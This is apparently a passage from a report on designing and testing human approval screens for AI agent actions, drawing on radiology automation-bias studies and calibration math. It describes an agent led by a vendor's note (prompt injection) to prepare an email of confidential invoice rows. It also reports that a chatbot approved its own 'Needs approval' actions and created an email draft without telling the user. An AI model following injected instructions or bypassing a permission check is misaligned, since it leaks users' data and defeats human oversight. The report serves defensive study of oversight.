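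Participants in the approval experiment denied more requests when they had more context, whereas radiologists flag fewer mammograms when they can see earlier ones. This is probably because the context differs. An agent's trace can reveal why an ordinary-looking request is harmful, while an old mammogram mostly shows what is normal for that patient. An approval screen can show both kinds of context. A $4,800 payment looks less alarming next to six similar payments to the same account, and more alarming if the account is new. But a familiar pattern can wrongly reassure reviewers, for example if the earlier payments were also fraudulent.

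Reviewers should see the comparison without having to click. In a Dutch study described in HealthDay's *Access to prior mammograms reduces unnecessary referrals*, 12 radiologists read 160 mammograms. When they had to request earlier images, they did so in only 24% to 33% of cases. Showing the images every time cut referrals by up to 44%. The study's lead author told Kram (2006), in *Access to Prior Mammograms Helps Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer*, that much of the benefit appeared to be lost when radiologists chose whether to see the earlier images. People can't easily tell in advance when more context would change their judgment.

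### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

A reviewer may also need to know what the agent passed over. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent's work beside its written plan, and could pause it or abandon the task.

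Tang and colleagues write that oversight made people less susceptible in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows that people avoided the manipulation more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box and fell from 40% to 25% for a page that made people think they had to register an account. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual figures are rough.

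Much of the gain seems to have come from caution and from the agent itself. Participants often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed. When Tang and colleagues earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were the hardest for the people overseeing it, who avoided them 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. So even when an agent stops at the right moment, the reviewer still needs to be able to see what is wrong.

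People overseeing the agent reported seeing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent clicked. Eight found it hard to follow the plan and the page side by side, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. For approvals, this suggests listing the main alternatives and any pre-selected options the agent left unchanged, and marking them on the page itself instead of in a second panel.

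### One approval screen

The table shows how a screen for the auditor request might look, from top to bottom. The details are invented.

| Element | What the reviewer sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Email report.csv (412 rows) to J. Ortiz, Ortiz Audit | The details come from the recorded call, and approval covers only this file and recipient |
| User's instruction | "Send the auditor summary totals only." Dana, 9:02 | The reviewer can judge the action against Dana's exact words |
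| File contents | The first ten rows, already open | A file of totals would look different, so this check can expose the error |
| Usual practice | The last three audit emails each had one page of totals | Like an earlier mammogram, this shows what is normal |
| Earlier steps | Step 2: read a vendor's note. Step 3: selected invoice rows. Step 4: wrote report.csv. The filter allowed all three, and no person reviewed them | The reviewer can see that the change followed a message from outside the company |
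| Gaps | None in the record of this file | An empty space could mean either that nothing is missing or that nobody checked |
| Can someone undo it? | No. The auditor will have a copy | A mistake here deserves more time than one in a draft |
| Combined effect | The file holds invoice rows from the ledger. Sending it would give them to the auditor. (Steps 3 and 4) | This is the fact that makes the request harmful, so it sits next to the buttons |
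| Buttons | Allow once. Deny this email. Deny and stop this approach. Ask Dana. Pass to a colleague | A plain denial doesn't tell the agent what to do next |

Several of these elements respond to specific complaints. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey answers, recommends showing clearly whether an action is reversible and distinguishing between denying one action and rejecting a whole approach. Here, "Deny this email" lets the agent write a new file with totals only, while "Deny and stop this approach" also tells it not to send the rows another way. Four of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative rather than just accept or reject. There is no "don't ask again" button, partly because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue more than a lasting preference.

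The screen lists who allowed the earlier steps because reviewers may otherwise assume that a person approved them. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, with a permission set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved actions itself. It created an email draft this way without telling the user.

The agent's own explanation belongs behind a link, labeled as the agent's. It may help a reviewer understand an unusual step, but in this case the agent had followed an attacker's instructions and might repeat the attacker's reasons. The screen also leaves out risk scores and recommendations, which have their own effects on reviewers.

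Most requests need much less context than this. For a reversible edit to a draft, the action and an undo button would be enough. If a file's data has passed through several other files, the screen should show the combined effect as a short chain that the reviewer can open link by link, such as "ledger → invoice rows → combined sheet → report.csv".

Nobody has tested this exact screen. The approval experiment supports showing the exact action, the user's instruction and the earlier steps, and gives weaker support to including a statement of their combined effect. The case for the other elements comes from other kinds of review or from users' requests. The statement of combined effect is also the riskiest element, because a reviewer who trusts it may stop reading the rest. Hossain and colleagues want a study in which some of these statements are wrong. A company can run a similar test by including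 a few seeded cases in which the statement misses the problem but the open file shows it.

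## Displaying confidence scores and automated advice

The screen for the auditor request left out the filter's score, which might have helped the reviewer. But people sometimes follow automated advice when their own judgment would have been right, which psychologists call automation bias. A designer therefore has to decide whether to show a score or verdict, whether to present it as a number, a word or a highlighted detail, and whether to show it before or after the reviewer makes their own judgment. The company also has to decide whether to record which reviewers disagree with it.

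### Chest X-rays with deliberately wrong advice

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists had to decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no advice the first time. In the other three sessions, each X-ray carried a label, "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

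The radiologists heard in one session that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. In the last session the result stayed on file and a box also marked the suspicious area on X-rays labelled abnormal. The table gives their errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels:

| Advice | Misses (4 cancers labelled normal) | False alarms (8 healthy patients labelled abnormal) |
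|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The experiment was very small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who guessed that the study was about behaviour. With five readers and four cancers, each miss rate is based on 20 decisions, so the rise from 2.7% to 33.0% represents about six more misses. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

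A larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, had similar results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which was right on the first ten and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

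Advice can still do more good than harm, because it is usually right. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists were more accurate with advice on the 78 X-rays with correct labels. As an invented example, suppose that a correct warning raises a reviewer's catch rate by 20 percentage points and a wrong "safe" label lowers it by 30. If s is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, then

change in catch rate = s × 20 − (1 − s) × 30

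The advice breaks even when s is 60%. With a filter that flags 90% of harmful requests, the overall catch rate rises from 70% to 85%, but the rate on harmful requests that the filter wrongly labels safe falls from 70% to 40%. The company most needs a person for those requests, since the filter could have blocked the other harmful requests by itself.

### Marking the region and keeping a record

The miss rate was lower with boxes than without them (20.7% against 33.0%), which is odd, because X-rays wrongly labelled normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays and left them more attention for these. Practice may also explain the difference, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

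Telling radiologists that the file would not include the AI's advice reduced false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5%. Misses also fell, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think agreeing with the AI feels safer when its result is on record, because disagreeing might count against the radiologist in a lawsuit. The participants faced no real legal risk, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital.

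A reviewer of agent actions may feel similar pressure if a log shows that they overrode a warning. But a company can't promise to delete the advice, because it needs the record to investigate incidents and check the filter. It could instead promise to judge reviewers by whether they were right, and never by how often they disagreed with the filter. Whether that would work as well as deletion is an open question.

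### At once, on request or after a first answer

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared three timings for showing advice. Students with no medical training searched mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The advice was a red box around a suspicious area. On mammograms with a cancer, the box marked the cancer in 60% of cases, marked the wrong place in 20% and was absent from the rest. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

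In the first experiment, 19 students missed 26% of cancers and had a false alarm rate of 30% when the box appeared immediately. When they had to ask for it, they missed 32% and the false alarm rate was 17%. They asked for advice on 34% of mammograms, and not reliably more often when a cancer was present. Like the Dutch radiologists who seldom requested earlier images, they couldn't tell when they needed help.

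In the second experiment, 20 students either saw the box at once or gave a first answer, saw the box and then answered again. Misses fell from 29% with immediate advice to 21% with delayed advice, and false alarms did not reliably change. Kunar recommends the delayed version for clinics, although students missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when the box came late and 6% when it came at once. They may have been reluctant to abandon their first answer.

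The gain from delay came from mammograms with a box in the wrong place. This gain is hard to interpret because students only answered "present" or "absent", so anyone misled by a misplaced box into saying "present" got credit for a cancer they hadn't seen. Discriminability did not improve overall. In an approval queue, a reviewer might likewise deny a payment because the filter flagged the amount, when the real problem is the account number. The denial would stop that payment, but the agent might then correct the amount and try again.

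Delayed advice could also make people search less carefully the first time, because they expect the software to catch whatever they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which readers who expected advice looked at less of the image beforehand. Kunar's students still missed fewer cancers overall. But they spent little more than a second on their first look and half a second on the second, so the result may not carry over to requests that take 40 seconds to review.

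### Radiologists' accuracy and eye movements

Gommers (2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*) tested when to show AI advice, using nine Dutch screening radiologists and a commercial AI system. The radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: without AI, with all the AI's results visible at once, and with its marks on suspicious areas hidden until they clicked a button. The set deliberately included 48 mammograms on which the AI did badly, giving low scores to cancers or high scores to healthy women.

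| AUC | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score good (102 mammograms) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AI score poor (48 mammograms) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All 150 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Even before they had any advice, the radiologists did poorly on the mammograms that the AI misread, and the advice made their performance worse. Hiding the marks until a radiologist asked for them made no reliable difference. But both versions immediately showed the AI's overall category for each mammogram (low, intermediate or elevated), so the experiment did not test what happens when a radiologist forms a judgment without any advice. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request, and three of those seven would have hidden the category as well.

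Eye tracking suggests that AI advice narrows a reviewer's search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists. With AI support, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the area of a tumour instead of 4.4. Their total reading time hardly changed, and their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. A narrower search is efficient when the AI is right, but it leaves less chance of finding something the AI overlooked.

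Spending longer on a case doesn't always mean checking it better, either. In the same study, according to Gommers, radiologists spent more time on the healthy mammograms that they recalled only after seeing the AI's result. A company therefore can't assume that advice is working just because reviewers spend longer on flagged requests.

Advice can also make people less likely to raise an alarm. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean time per examination from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity, the share of healthy women readers correctly cleared, rose by 28%, but sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%. Cancer was far more common in the study's examinations than in ordinary screening, so the balance could differ in a clinic.

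### The wording of a message

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a short text beside the mammogram. They ran four experiments with a total of 152 untrained participants, and again 10% of the images contained a cancer. The text beside suspicious images read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other images had no text in two of the experiments, and in the other two they were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

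Participants missed the fewest cancers when only suspicious images carried a message, "Cancer Present". They missed more when every image carried a message, and false alarms did not differ. Showing a reassuring verdict therefore seems worse than showing none, though people who know that the software flags suspicious images may still take a missing flag as reassurance.

The advantage of the definite wording is less useful than it looks. "Cancer Present" appeared on 110 images, 90 of which had no cancer. The participants did not know how accurate the software was and finished in about half an hour. A reviewer who saw "Harmful" every day and found it wrong four times out of five would probably stop believing it. Patterson and Kunar also had no group without advice, so we can use their results to rank the messages but not to tell whether any of them is better than no advice.

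Warning people that advice is fallible has had mixed results. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told some participants that the computer-aided detection boxes could cause them to miss a cancer, and others that the boxes were a great help. The two groups made similar errors. A much blunter warning told participants to ignore the boxes because they were often wrong. When half the images contained a cancer, this group made fewer misses and false alarms on images with misplaced boxes than a group told to use the boxes. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

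Neither group received neutral instructions, so the difference may partly reflect the harm of encouraging people to trust the boxes. In any case, a company that has to tell reviewers to ignore its automated advice should remove that advice. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under a score resembles the mild warning, which had no measurable effect.

### A "normal" label and a late warning in German screening

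Germany's breast-screening programme is a field example of automated advice given at two different moments. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed results from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and for 260,739 of the women, at least one of them used a viewer with AI.

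The viewer labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the list, before anyone opened them. It showed nothing at first for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the viewer displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning. Readers in Sweden's MASAI trial also read each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

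| Women in the AI group | "Normal" label beforehand | Warning after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Radiologists' response | Sent 8,032 to a consensus meeting despite the label | Accepted 1,077 warnings |
| Recalled for tests | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Cancers missed | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers found after warnings, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The missed cancers in the last row are those in cases where everyone believed a "normal" label and those in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the warning. Finding them takes two to three years of follow-up, which the 2025 paper does not include.

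The group without the AI viewer provides limited evidence of the label's effect. The software also scored that group's mammograms and classed 107,164 as normal. Radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. At the higher rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the mammograms labelled normal instead of 20. The label may have led them to overlook the other 16, but a gap of that size is close to what chance could produce. Radiologists also did not automatically clear the women whose mammograms were labelled normal. They recalled 12.3 per 1,000 of these women, compared with 10.8 per 1,000 in the group without the viewer.

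Comparing the groups is risky because mammograms were not assigned to them at random. Radiologists chose a viewer for each mammogram, sometimes after seeing its label in the list. Some read all the "normal" ones in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software, which had better tools for suspicious cases, so the group without AI ended up with more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given their radiologists and label. After the correction, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recall rates were similar. The correction can't remove differences that the researchers did not measure, and the overall gain combines the effects of both kinds of advice.

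Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal, 30 seconds on those with no advice and 99 seconds on those that set off the warning system. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls 15% lower. For the lowest scores, skipping the human reading might be little worse than having people skim mammograms already labelled normal.

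### What a displayed 90% should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a filter scores 1,000 requests as 90% safe, about 100 of them should turn out to be harmful. If only 30 do, reviewers who rely on the score will overestimate the risk, and if 300 do, they will underestimate it.

A score can lose its calibration when a company moves a filter from a test set to a live queue. Suppose the filter is calibrated on a set in which half the requests are harmful, and it scores a request as 90% likely to be harmful. In that set, such a score is nine times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The queue in the running example holds 18 harmful requests and 982 harmless ones, so the chance that this request is harmful is

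(18 × 9) ÷ (18 × 9 + 982) = 162 ÷ 1,144 ≈ 14%

A flag reading "90% harmful" would be wrong roughly six times out of seven, even though the filter separates harmful from harmless requests just as well as it did in testing.

To correct the score, the company has to measure how often requests with each score prove harmful in its own queue. It should check a random sample that includes requests the reviewers allowed, because counting only denials would build the reviewers' mistakes into the score. Checking a thousand requests scored at 90% would show the share that are harmless to within about two percentage points. A sample of that size would be much less informative for a score of 99.8%, because it should contain two harmful requests and could easily contain none or four.

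Calibration is not enough to make a score useful. A filter that scored every request in this queue as 98.2% safe would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help reviewers choose which ones to deny. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that a confidence score improves decisions when it tends to be high for correct advice and low for wrong advice. Even an accurate filter can have poor scores by this standard, if they are as high for its wrong verdicts as for its correct ones.

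### Numbers, explanations and forced first judgments

Studies of numeric confidence scores in other kinds of decisions have had inconsistent results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews one study in which a model's confidence scores barely affected people's trust, while its stated and observed accuracy mattered more. In another, confidence scores helped people trust the model at the right times but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and the model made together. A third found that people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. The paper's own experiment improved decisions by adjusting calibrated scores with prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. An approval screen that adjusted scores this way would show reviewers numbers its designers knew were inaccurate.

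An AI's stated certainty can affect people's confidence more than whether its advice is correct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference in confidence between correct and incorrect advice was only about half as large. Adding an explanation did not change participants' confidence.

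Explanations seem to help when they make the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. The review also finds that making people commit to a judgment before they see the advice has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in one study it reports, of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three such measures did not reduce the bias.

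People who answer first can also give good advice too little weight. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They would have done much better by copying the AI, which they knew was right about 76% of the time. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

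The test closest to agent work used plans that an AI proposed for writing tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that prompting people to question a plan's assumptions reduced both overreliance and underreliance, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding a second kind of prompt brought no further benefit, although participants thought it more helpful. It may therefore be worth adding one question about assumptions to a plan review, but probably not a checklist.

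There is less evidence from content moderators. In interviews for *Venire* (2024), a system that helps Reddit moderators send difficult cases to a panel, three moderators said they skipped the model's prediction when they felt sure. Two tried to decide before looking at it, and another usually checked it because that took only a second. These accounts don't show whether the predictions made anyone more accurate. Other moderation research, such as *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022), uses the confidence score only to choose what people review.

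### A rule for agent approvals

A company should use a low risk score only to route requests, and not show it to reviewers. A "safe" label will discourage them from reading carefully, and if the company trusts the score enough to show that label, it should consider letting the action run without review. It can show reviewers a high score, provided that the screen also gives a reason they can check.

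| What the filter has | What to do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A low score | Route the request and show nothing | A routine refund |
| A high score with no checkable reason | Route it to a specialist or a second reader, and show nothing | An unusual series of file edits |
| A high score with a checkable reason | Show the reason if the reviewer tries to allow the action | A payment to an account added today |
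| An exact mismatch found by a simple rule | Show it at once, beside the detail concerned | The invoice is for $310 and the payment is for $3,100 |

The last row is an exception because correct advice worked better in Kunar's experiment when it was shown immediately, and a comparison of two recorded amounts is almost never wrong. Showing the comparison early may still draw attention away from the rest of the request. The rule otherwise follows the German warning system. Gommers also suggests showing AI results only when they conflict with the reader's judgment, or only when the AI's confidence in them is very high.

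For the earlier request to pay Northside Supplies $4,800, the reviewer sees the payment, the invoice and the relevant steps, but no score. If they deny it, nothing more appears. If they click "Allow", the application holds the payment and shows a message: "This account was added today. The number came from an email attachment." Each sentence links to the recorded step, and the new account number appears beside the one on the supplier's previous invoice. The reviewer can then choose "Deny" or "Allow anyway", with neither selected in advance.

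"Risk: 87%" would be a poor substitute. The reviewer can't check it or use it to decide whether to look at the amount, the account or the recipient. If the company wants to show how often flagged payments are harmful, it can add a count from its own queue, such as "42 of the last 300 payments with this warning were harmful". This is the same 14% as in the calibration example, and it shows that most flagged payments are fine. Like the rest of the screen, the message should come from recorded events.

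Late warnings would add fairly little work in the running example. At the rates Anthropic reports for both stages of its filter, the second stage would flag about 17 of the harmful requests in the queue and 40 of the harmless ones. Reviewers who catch 70% of harmful requests and wrongly deny 5% of harmless ones would first try to allow about five of the flagged harmful requests and 38 of the flagged harmless ones. They would therefore see about 43 warnings a day, and roughly one in eight would be right. In Germany, at least one in eleven warnings was right, and radiologists accepted about half of them.

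If the reviewers accept half of the correct warnings and a quarter of the wrong ones, they would stop about 2.6 more harmful actions a day and wrongly deny 9.5 more harmless ones. If a warning takes as long to read as a request, each extra harmful action stopped would cost about $40 at the earlier prices. The reviewers would probably stop fewer than this, because people and filters tend to miss the same requests. Letting the filter block these requests by itself would stop about 17 harmful actions instead of 15, but nobody could overrule its false alarms.

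Reviewers could come to rely on the warning and read less carefully before they click. The company should therefore save each reviewer's first answer as well as the final one. If first answers get worse after the company introduces the warnings, reviewers are relying on the filter, and requests it fails to flag are more likely to get through.

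## Testing an approval interface before and after release

Nobody has tested the combination of grouping by task, a context screen and a late warning, and each could change how well the others work. A company that adopts all three has to test whether its own reviewers catch more harmful actions than before. In the running example, suppose the company wants to know whether a new approval screen raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%.

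### Choosing the outcomes

The company should write down which outcomes it will measure before it sees any results, because if it measures enough things, one of them will probably favour the new screen by chance. It needs five outcomes: catch rate, false denial rate, decision time, delay, and how well the reviewer can describe the action afterwards.

The plain catch rate treats a misnamed file and a leaked database alike. To count serious harm more heavily, the company can give each seeded test case a weight, such as the loss if the action had run:

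weighted catch rate = total weight of the cases caught ÷ total weight of all cases

Suppose a test set has 80 minor cases worth $50 each and 20 severe ones worth $5,000 each:

| | Minor cases caught | Severe cases caught | Plain catch rate | Weighted catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76% | 42% |
| Screen B | 56 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74% | 89% |

Screen B is the better choice, even though it catches fewer cases. But the weighted rate depends almost entirely on the 20 severe cases, so it is only about as precise as a plain rate from 22 cases. The company should report both rates and make sure the set has enough severe cases.

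Decision time runs from opening a request to answering it, while delay also includes the wait in the queue. Both need a median as well as a mean, because a few slow decisions can distort the mean. In a study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, English mammogram readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman but a mean of 69.

To measure understanding, the application can hide the request after a small, random share of decisions and ask the reviewer what the action does, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The questions should come without warning, since reviewers who expect a quiz will read more carefully. The answers also show whether a reviewer denied a request for the right reason. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, comprehension rose from 57.1% with the conventional prompt to 81.7% with the organised view.

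### Approval rate, speed and confidence

An approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching harm. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would approve 98.2% of the forwarded requests and someone who reads nothing would approve 100%, while the company's actual reviewers approve 93.8%.

Approval trends are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agent-written code rose, which could reflect either habituation or better code. They suggest showing reviewers their approval trend beside data on later defects, which would help distinguish the two.

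Reviewers may decide quickly because they are careless or because the screen is clear. In the approval experiment, reviewers were fastest with the conventional prompt and let the most harm through, but they were both faster and safer with the organised view than with the chronological log. Time stamps can also include waiting time as well as review time. In the code reviews, the time from submission to review had almost no correlation with approval (0.08), probably because most of it was time in the queue.

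Reviewers' reported confidence needs to be checked against whether their decisions were correct. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better. In the approval experiment, the score fell from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the organised view, which Hossain and colleagues describe as better calibration. But accuracy also rose, from 68.3% to 80.8%. If participants had always given their group's accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.217 and 0.155. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from higher accuracy, with little from participants getting better at judging when they were right.

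### Setting up the comparison

The test participants should be the people who will use the screen, working through their usual queue. Seeded cases are mixed in with real requests, and the application blocks the seeded cases from running.

Which screen to use as the control depends on what the company wants to learn. To decide whether to switch, it can compare the new screen with the current one. But if the new screen performs better, that comparison won't show whether the extra facts or their arrangement helped. Hossain and colleagues separated the two by comparing their organised view with a log that held the same facts. A company should add such a control if part of the new screen is expensive, such as the software that tracks where each file came from.

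Each test scenario should appear on both screens, so that a hard one affects both results equally. The company has only two reviewers, so one can see a scenario on the current screen and the other on the new screen a few days later. The screen each reviewer uses in each sitting should be chosen at random.

Test sessions have to be long enough for habituation to appear. In one experiment reanalysed by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, readers' catch rate rose by 15 percentage points over a session of only 27 mammograms, but it fell in some of the longer sessions. A half-hour session might end while people are still learning. Sessions of at least 100 requests, which take over an hour, are safer. The test should also last several weeks, since people may read a screen carefully just because it is new.

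### Rare harm and enough test cases

As the next part explains, the company needs about 293 harmful cases for each screen. If it built a separate test queue, the size of that queue would depend on how rare the harmful cases were:

| Prevalence in the test | Requests per screen | Review time per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 586 | 6.5 hours |
| 10% | 2,930 | 33 hours |
| 1.8% (the filtered queue) | about 16,300 | 181 hours |
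| 0.2% (the unfiltered queue) | 146,500 | 1,628 hours |

Evans and colleagues settled for comparing two different settings in their breast-screening study, because reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would have taken too long and adding many cancers to the clinic's workload would have revealed the test.

A company can avoid most of the extra reading time by testing in its live queue, where reviewers have to read the ordinary requests anyway. The test then adds only the 586 test cases for the two screens, which take 6.5 hours to read. A short session in which half the requests are harmful is still useful for discarding bad designs early.

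The company may choose the wrong screen if it picks the one with the highest overall accuracy in such a session. In the approval experiment, where half the requests were harmful, the organised view was more accurate than the conventional prompt. If the catch and false denial rates stayed the same in a queue where 1.8% of requests are harmful, the conventional prompt would be more accurate, at 90.8% against 85.7%, because it produces fewer false denials. The company should compare catches and false denials separately and assign a value to each.

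People may also behave differently when they know they are in a study. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. But *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), in which nine radiologists reread mammograms that the clinic had already assessed, reports that they performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. That comparison may favour the clinic, because doctors find many cancers by following up mammograms that the clinic flagged. Even so, laboratory results could overstate or understate performance, so the final comparison should take place on the job.

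### How many cases and reviewers

By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and at least an 80% chance of finding a real one (its power). The number of harmful cases needed for each screen is then

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The constants are z(97.5%) and z(80%). For 70% and 80%,

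n = [1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.608]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 293

Telling 70% from 75% would take about 1,250 cases per screen, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent. Twenty decisions by one person tell the company less than one decision by each of twenty people, because a careful person catches more in all of them. If each screen has its own group of reviewers and each person judges m harmful cases, the company should multiply n by

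1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is zero if all reviewers are equally good and grows as they differ. At an average catch rate of 70%, a ρ of 0.05 means that reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With that value:

| Harmful cases per reviewer | Cases per screen | Reviewers per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 5 | 352 | 71 |
| 10 | 425 | 43 |
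| 20 | 571 | 29 |
| 50 | 1,011 | 21 |

Giving each reviewer more cases can't fully replace adding reviewers. With this ρ, each screen needs at least 15 reviewers, however many cases each one judges. Anthropic avoided the problem by giving each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command.

The company in the running example has only two reviewers, not 15, so both should use both screens. Differences in their general skill then largely cancel out, and 293 cases per screen are about enough. At 20 test cases a day, the test takes 30 working days. The result applies only to these two people, though. If the new screen raises one reviewer's catch rate by 20 points and does nothing for the other, the average gain of 10 points is of little use for predicting how much the screen would help the next person the company hires.

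Scenarios can cluster too. If the 293 cases are ten stories with the names changed, a screen that happens to suit two of the stories will look better than it is. A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of clustering:

log odds of denying = β₀ + β₁ × (new screen) + β₂ × (harmful) + β₃ × (new screen and harmful) + reviewer + scenario

The last two terms give each reviewer and each scenario its own starting level. β₁ measures how much readier reviewers are to deny harmless requests with the new screen, and β₃ measures how much larger that change is for harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues also included terms for participant and scenario. With more reviewers, the company should also let the screen's effect vary by reviewer.

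A new screen may do harm even if a test of it is inconclusive. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised view reduced approvals of harmless requests by 1.7 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ran from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. They could not claim that it kept those approvals within five points of the log's rate. The running example has far more harmless requests, nearly 15,000 per screen in 30 days, so a test there could measure a change in false denials to within about half a point. Someone would have to check about 60 denials a day to find the wrong ones.

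The company should also analyse the results once, at the end. If it checks five times along the way and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

### Monitoring the live queue

After release, the company can keep the old screen for a random tenth of sittings. If catch rates fall on both screens, the agents, the test cases or the reviewers have probably changed. If they fall only on the new screen, reviewers may have got used to it. Only about 40 test cases a month would appear on the old screen, so detecting anything but a large difference would take several months. To compare delay, the company has to switch screens for whole days at a time, because a slow screen holds up everyone's requests in a shared queue.

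The other test cases show how the catch rate varies by reviewer and by when the case appears in a review session. The company should record the reviewer and the case's position in the session every time, since an average catch rate of 80% could come from one reviewer at 90% and another at 70%.

Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. In the running example, though, even a perfect reviewer would have about a one-in-six chance of approving all of any given 100 consecutive forwarded requests. With the test cases in the queue, that chance falls to about one in 45, so a long run becomes a better reason to check.

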